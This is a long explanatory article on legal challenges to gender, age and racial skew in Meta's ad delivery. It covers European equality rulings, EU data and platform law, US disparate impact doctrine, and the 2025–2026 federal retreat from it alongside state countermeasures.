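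Floriane Volt of the Fondation des Femmes argued that the harm was especially serious because male-dominated sectors tend to pay more and offer better careers. This is a reply to the argument that showing some job ads mostly to men and others mostly to women balances out. Global Witness measured who saw the ads but did not publish a comparison of what the jobs paid, so its tests don't show how large the difference in pay is.

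### What the decisions can and cannot do

Neither decision binds Meta. HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* describes the Dutch decision as an order, but Dotto reports that it is not binding, though a court that later heard the case would have to consider it.

The French authority, the Défenseur des droits, also works mainly through recommendations and the courts. According to its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), it made 268 formal decisions that year, of which 100 made recommendations and 120 submitted observations to courts. If a company ignores a recommendation, the 2011 law that governs the authority lets it issue a formal demand and then publish a special report, which could embarrass a company like Meta. The authority can't fine Meta for discriminating.

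The lack of a named victim mattered little in either country. The Court of Justice had dealt with a similar issue in 2008, in a case about Feryn, a Belgian firm that installed garage doors. One of its directors had said publicly that the firm would not hire immigrants because customers didn't want them in their homes. A Belgian equality body sued, although no rejected applicant had come forward. The court held that direct discrimination could occur without an identifiable victim, because such statements were likely to deter people from applying.

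The Dutch and French bodies were also deciding whether a practice was lawful, which they could judge from a pattern across many users. The American court in Opiotennione's case was deciding whether one woman could sue, so it had to consider what she had lost.

The disadvantage of this route is that nobody receives compensation. To get damages, a Dutch woman who would have liked the chef's job would have to go to court and probably show that she would have seen the ad and had a real chance of being hired. Since 2020, Dutch law has let foundations claim damages for a whole group, so women would not have to sue one by one. A court would still need to value the loss, and if it averaged 20 cents per missed ad, as in Robin's case, even many claims together might not cover the cost of bringing them.

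The duty to monitor is also vaguer than Meta's American housing settlement. According to the complainants' lawyers' summary, the Dutch duty has no numerical target and no outside reviewer, so Meta and its critics could disagree indefinitely about how much correction is enough.

The complaints to data protection authorities could in theory lead to heavier sanctions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to process personal data fairly, and the Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told CNN that the Institute's decision could lead to fines or orders to change particular algorithms. But Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin, so the Irish authority would normally lead a case about the company's data processing across the EU.

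### Why the EU's ad rule leaves out sex and age

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, forbids platforms to show ads based on profiling that uses "special categories" of personal data. The GDPR lists these categories as racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, health, and sex life or sexual orientation.

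Sex and age are not on the list, which comes from a data protection law and covers facts people may need to keep private. Most people don't hide their sex or approximate age, though employers often discriminate by both. Another article bans profiling-based ads aimed at minors, but it doesn't protect older job seekers.

The rule would probably forbid a tool like Facebook's old ethnic affinity menu. It is less certain to cover a delivery system that produces an ethnic skew from people's clicks on music or food. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that the GDPR's list of sensitive data includes data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, so a complainant could argue that such clicks count. Under equality law, the complainant could start from the skew.

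In late 2024, Meta began offering EU users "less personalized" ads. These relied on much less data about behavior, but Meta said they still used age, gender and location. A woman who chose them for privacy might still not see an ad for a mechanic's job because of her sex.

The omission does make sex discrimination easier to detect. The GDPR generally restricts the use of data on ethnic origin even for detecting discrimination, the problem that *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* addresses, but it has no such special restriction for sex. Meta could therefore do the monitoring that the Dutch Institute called for with information most users have already given it.

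Two other EU laws may eventually matter more. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their systems, including ad systems, pose to fundamental rights. The AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems intended for recruitment, including those that place targeted job ads, as high-risk, so their developers must check them for bias. It is unclear whether this covers a general ad system that also carries job ads, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

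### Since the decisions

Little seems to have changed by late 2026. Bannor discussed the case with Anadolu Ajansı that October, and the published interview mentioned neither a lawsuit over the job ads nor a change to Meta's algorithm. This is only weak evidence that neither had happened, since Meta could change its system without announcing it.

Dutch courts can bind Meta when someone sues. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to change how it offers its chronological feed, in a case that the digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought under the Digital Services Act. That law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling, but Meta's app returned users to the profiled feed after they closed it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. That breach was easy to describe, and the court could specify what Meta had to fix. In a case about job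 ads, a judge would have to decide how much the mix of men and women in an ad's audience may differ from that of a comparison group, and which group to use.

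## The American dispute over judging a practice by its effect on groups

An American judge who hears a disparate impact claim must also choose a comparison group and decide how large a difference matters. Courts have done this since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Duke Power, an electric company, required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Black workers met these conditions less often than white workers, and neither had much to do with doing the jobs well. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

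The theory of disparate impact is well suited to ad delivery because a claimant can challenge the software itself and measure its effects across millions of auctions. Anyone who sues in federal court still needs standing. The federal government, however, has been abandoning the theory since April 2025.

### The three steps, applied to an apartment ad

Congress wrote the test into Title VII, the employment law, in 1991. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less impact. HUD adopted a similar test for housing in 2013, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing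 Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026).

Suppose a landlord in Columbus advertises an apartment on Facebook to all adults in the area. Half of the eligible audience is Black, but only 30% of the people who see the ad are.

The claimant has to name the practice that caused this result. The landlord chose clicks as the goal but doesn't control the software, so Meta's ranking of housing ads by predicted response is a more natural practice to challenge. The claimant could also challenge the whole delivery system, as the Equal Rights Center did over college ads. Title VII allows this when nobody can separate the parts of a process for analysis. The Fair Housing Act has no such provision, though outsiders would struggle to separate Meta's predictions from its bids and pacing.

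Meta could reply that rival advertisers caused the skew by bidding more for Black users. The claimant's best answer would be a paired test like the ones Ali and colleagues ran, which can rule out that explanation.

The landlord might also object to the comparison group, because some people in the eligible audience can't afford the apartment. If 40% of the Black users and 60% of the white users earn enough to rent it, Black people make up 40% of the possible tenants, and the skew is 10 percentage points instead of 20. This objection has some merit, because courts in job cases generally compare people who are qualified for the job.

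At the second step, Meta would argue that relevant ads help landlords fill apartments cheaply. HUD's rule requires the practice to be necessary to achieve a substantial and legitimate interest. A court could doubt that Meta's practice meets this test, because a landlord with one apartment needs one suitable tenant rather than as many clicks as possible.

Meta has built a possible alternative, VRS, but in tests by Imana and colleagues it raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. With $500, a landlord would reach about 4,460 people at 11.2 cents each, instead of 5,000 at 10 cents. The claim may depend on whether a court thinks the lower reach is close enough to the original.

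Meta might also point out that other ads reach more of the groups that these ads miss. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense. A state agency had used a written test that Black candidates failed more often, then promoted enough of those who passed to balance the overall numbers. The Court held that the promotions did not excuse the test, because the law protects individuals. By the same reasoning, ads for city apartments that mostly reach Black users wouldn't excuse ads for suburban homes that mostly miss them. But *Teal* concerned one set of promotions at one employer, and a court might not extend it to thousands of unrelated ads.

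### How far each law allows such claims

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. A Dallas nonprofit had argued that the state approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The majority relied partly on the Act's ban on making a home "otherwise unavailable" because of race, since the words "otherwise unavailable" refer to results rather than motives.

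The Court also limited these claims by requiring the claimant to show that the defendant's policy caused the statistical disparity, and by giving defendants room to explain the valid interests their policies serve. In 2016 the trial court ruled that the nonprofit had not met this standard, because it had blamed the state's use of discretion in general, not a specific policy. Someone who challenges ad delivery has an advantage on this point, since software applies the same method to every ad. But a platform could argue that it made nothing unavailable, because a person who misses an ad may still be able to rent the apartment.

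Title VII expressly allows disparate impact claims about jobs, but it is unclear whom to sue. Meta is liable only if it counts as an employment agency, which the truckers' lawyers have not yet established, and an employer can argue that it did not choose the skew in who saw its ad.

Older job seekers have less protection. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law in 2005, but in a case brought by existing employees. The relevant provision forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that harm any individual because of age. Two federal appeals courts have held that it does not protect outside applicants.

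In *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2016), a 49-year-old man applied for a sales job. The company's guidelines favored people two or three years out of college and told recruiters to avoid those with eight to ten years in sales. He learned of the guidelines from lawyers more than two years later. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), a 58-year-old lawyer applied for a job limited to people with three to seven years of experience, and the company hired a 29-year-old.

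Both courts thought it important that Congress had added job applicants to the matching part of Title VII in 1972 but never to the age law. The dissenting judges in *Kleber* objected that the law protects "any individual", and that it makes little sense to protect a 55-year-old who seeks a transfer but not one who applies from outside. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case. The rulings bind federal courts in Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. They affect an ad open to all adults that the software shows mostly to younger people, but not an explicit age limit on a job ad, which is disparate treatment.

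The credit law has a similar gap, because it forbids discrimination against an "applicant", and someone who never saw a loan ad usually hasn't applied. For decades, a federal regulation narrowed the gap by recognizing disparate impact and forbidding lenders to discourage people from applying. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, changed both parts in 2026.

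### The case against judging by effects

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), whose stated policy is to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority and to review pending investigations, lawsuits and existing court orders that relied on the theory. The review could have included the 2022 settlement with Meta, since the government had alleged disparate impact as well as disparate treatment, but there seems to be no public sign that the government tried to end the settlement early.

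The order's main argument is that the law should treat people as individuals and guarantee equal opportunity, not equal results. According to the order, a firm that fears a lawsuit whenever results differ between groups will try to equalize them, and so will "consider race and engage in racial balancing".

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel developed the argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion issued on June 9, 2026. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself illegal discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The office argues that nearly every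 hiring requirement affects some group more than others, so disparate impact liability pressures employers to discriminate to avoid being accused of discrimination.

The office would keep disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent, but it reads each step of the test much more strictly against claimants than HUD does in its housing rule.

| Step | HUD's housing rule | Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII |
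|---|---|---|
| Effect | The practice caused the disparity or predictably will | The practice itself caused it, not outside factors or other practices |
| Justification | The practice is necessary to a substantial, legitimate interest | The practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose |
| Alternative | Another practice could serve the interest with less discriminatory effect | Another practice would be equally effective, taking cost into account |

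The landlord's ad would probably be lawful under the stricter version. Rival bids are an outside factor, relevant ads clearly help a business, and a correction that reaches 540 fewer people for the same money isn't equally effective. The office was interpreting employment law, but it drew heavily on *Inclusive Communities*, so a defendant in a housing case could use its reasoning.

VRS supports part of the office's argument, because Meta built it to settle a government lawsuit and it adjusts bids to meet numerical targets for race. The office contends that even race-neutral steps are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. VRS would be suspect on that view, though the opinion doesn't discuss ads. The comparison with New Haven is also weaker because the firefighters lost promotions they had competed for, while a user VRS passes over misses one showing of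 an ad.

### What the agencies have done

The EEOC acted first on pending cases. In a September 2025 memo, it gave staff until the end of that month to close all charges based only on unintentional discrimination, with limited exceptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Workers would get letters by October 31 that let them sue within 90 days. An agency spokesperson said the EEOC would still accept charges under any legal theory, MarketBeat reported. The memo may not have covered the truckers' charge against Meta, because their lawyers also argue that Facebook's software uses age and gender directly.

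A right to sue is of little use to someone who doesn't know which ads they missed. The EEOC can investigate without waiting for a worker to complain, and it can demand records before anyone sues.

The EEOC has also given up tools for finding unintentional discrimination. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's annual review, reports that the agency eliminated the jobs of many statisticians and labor economists, who are needed to build such cases about AI in recruiting. In December 2026 the commission approved a final rule rescinding its 1978 guidelines on employee selection, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The guidelines contain the "four-fifths rule", which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's. Speicher and colleagues based their 1.25 threshold for discriminatory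 ad audiences on this rule.

On December 8 the commission also voted 2–1 to stop requiring large employers to report their workers' race and sex each year. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas argued that the reports could encourage discrimination and that the agency can still subpoena the data. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replied that erasing data "will make it harder to prove" discrimination, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports don't show who saw a job ad, but if companies publish fewer workforce figures, researchers will find it harder to design audits like the comparison of Nvidia and Netflix.

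The CFPB published its final changes to the credit rules on April 22, 2026, and they took effect on July 21, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the GAO, the federal audit office. The bureau removed the "effects test" and now holds that the credit law does not recognize disparate impact, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*, its page on the regulation. One of its reasons is that the Supreme Court has never held that every discrimination law allows such claims, according to Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*. The credit law also lacks a phrase like the housing law's about making homes unavailable. Supporters of the old rule reply that for nearly 50 years regulators had read the law to cover effects. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes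 Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

The new rule on discouraging applicants matters more for ads. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the rule now covers statements of intent to discriminate and no longer covers encouraging statements aimed at certain groups. Suppose a bank shows a friendly credit card ad only to men. The ad contains no statement that women will be refused, so a woman who wasn't shown it can hardly claim that the bank discouraged her. She could still argue that choosing viewers by sex is disparate treatment, but the bank would answer that she never applied. If the software skewed the audience toward men without using sex as a factor, the rule leaves her no federal claim under the credit law.

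Mortgages are an exception because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes, so the change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer law organization NCLC, reports that a lawsuit in federal court in Washington, D.C., seeks to overturn the rule. The rule was apparently still in force in early December 2026.

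HUD has moved more slowly. On January 14, 2026, it proposed to remove its disparate impact rule for housing and leave the subject to the courts (HUD, 2026). A later HUD notice about organizations that receive its funding still described this as a proposal, and HUD apparently had not adopted a final rule by early December. Even if HUD removes the rule, plaintiffs will still be able to bring disparate impact claims under *Inclusive Communities*, but each court will have to decide how strict the three steps are.

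In April 2024, HUD had also warned in guidance that both the targeting and the delivery of digital housing ads could violate the Fair Housing Act without any intent to discriminate. It advised platforms to test their systems and look for less discriminatory alternatives. HUD has since revoked a number of guidance documents that it considered inconsistent with the act, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The guidance on ads was probably one of them.

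In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission joined other agencies in giving up disparate impact (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

### The case for judging by effects

Defenders of disparate impact say its critics misdescribe it. Trump's order refers to a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ. But under the three-step test, a company can keep a practice that harms one group more if it has a good reason and no better option. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) makes the same point in describing the test for workers. The Dallas nonprofit lost its case despite having statistics on its side. This is a good answer to the claim that any difference is enough to lose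 a lawsuit, but a weaker answer to the worry that the law puts pressure on companies, since a company may change its practices to avoid the expense of a trial it would win.

Defenders also argue that without disparate impact liability, nobody would be responsible for exclusion by software. A model that predicts clicks has no motive, and the engineers who built it may never have thought about race or sex. Facebook's Special Ad Audience tool, for example, still reproduced most of the gender imbalance in an advertiser's list after Facebook had removed gender from its inputs. If liability required intent, Facebook could defend the tool by showing that it did not use gender, and an employer that had uploaded a staff list in good faith could say that it meant no harm.

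A claimant could still show intent by proving that a company knew of the skew and wanted it, or that the software used a protected characteristic. Meta's internal records might contain proof of either, but a claimant usually gets them only after a judge has let the case proceed. A disparate impact claim can reach that stage with evidence that outsiders can collect, such as the results of paired ads.

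The federal retreat has not changed the statutes. The June opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, and private claimants can still ask courts to apply the usual test. Former EEOC officials so consider the opinion a risk to employers who rely on it, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). But in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination, and the Justice Department wants courts to read employment law the same way. If they do, private lawsuits over ad delivery will become much harder to win.

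### States that kept the theory

State officials can enforce their own laws, often without identifying a person who missed an ad. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment remain enforceable, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). In 2025, New Jersey adopted rules on disparate impact, and Massachusetts settled with a student lender whose AI models could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* concludes that the risk for lenders has moved from federal supervision to state enforcement and private lawsuits.

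California and Illinois have rules that apply directly to recruiting. California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025, and they give systems that direct job ads to targeted groups as an example. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in recruitment if it has a discriminatory effect, or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Both states' rules focus mainly on employers, so an employer could be responsible for a skew in an ad's audience that only the platform can correct. That may lead employers to ask platforms for audience data, which would be useful, but it may also lead them to stop advertising there, which wouldn't help.

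By contrast, Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, forbids systems built or used with the intent to discriminate, and provides that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. An ad delivery system that produced the same skew in both states could therefore create a legal problem in Illinois but not in Texas.

Trump's order also told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact. Title VII generally leaves state discrimination laws in place, except those that require or permit something Title VII forbids. If courts accepted that disparate impact rules force employers to balance their workforces by race, the federal government could argue that the state laws fall within that exception.
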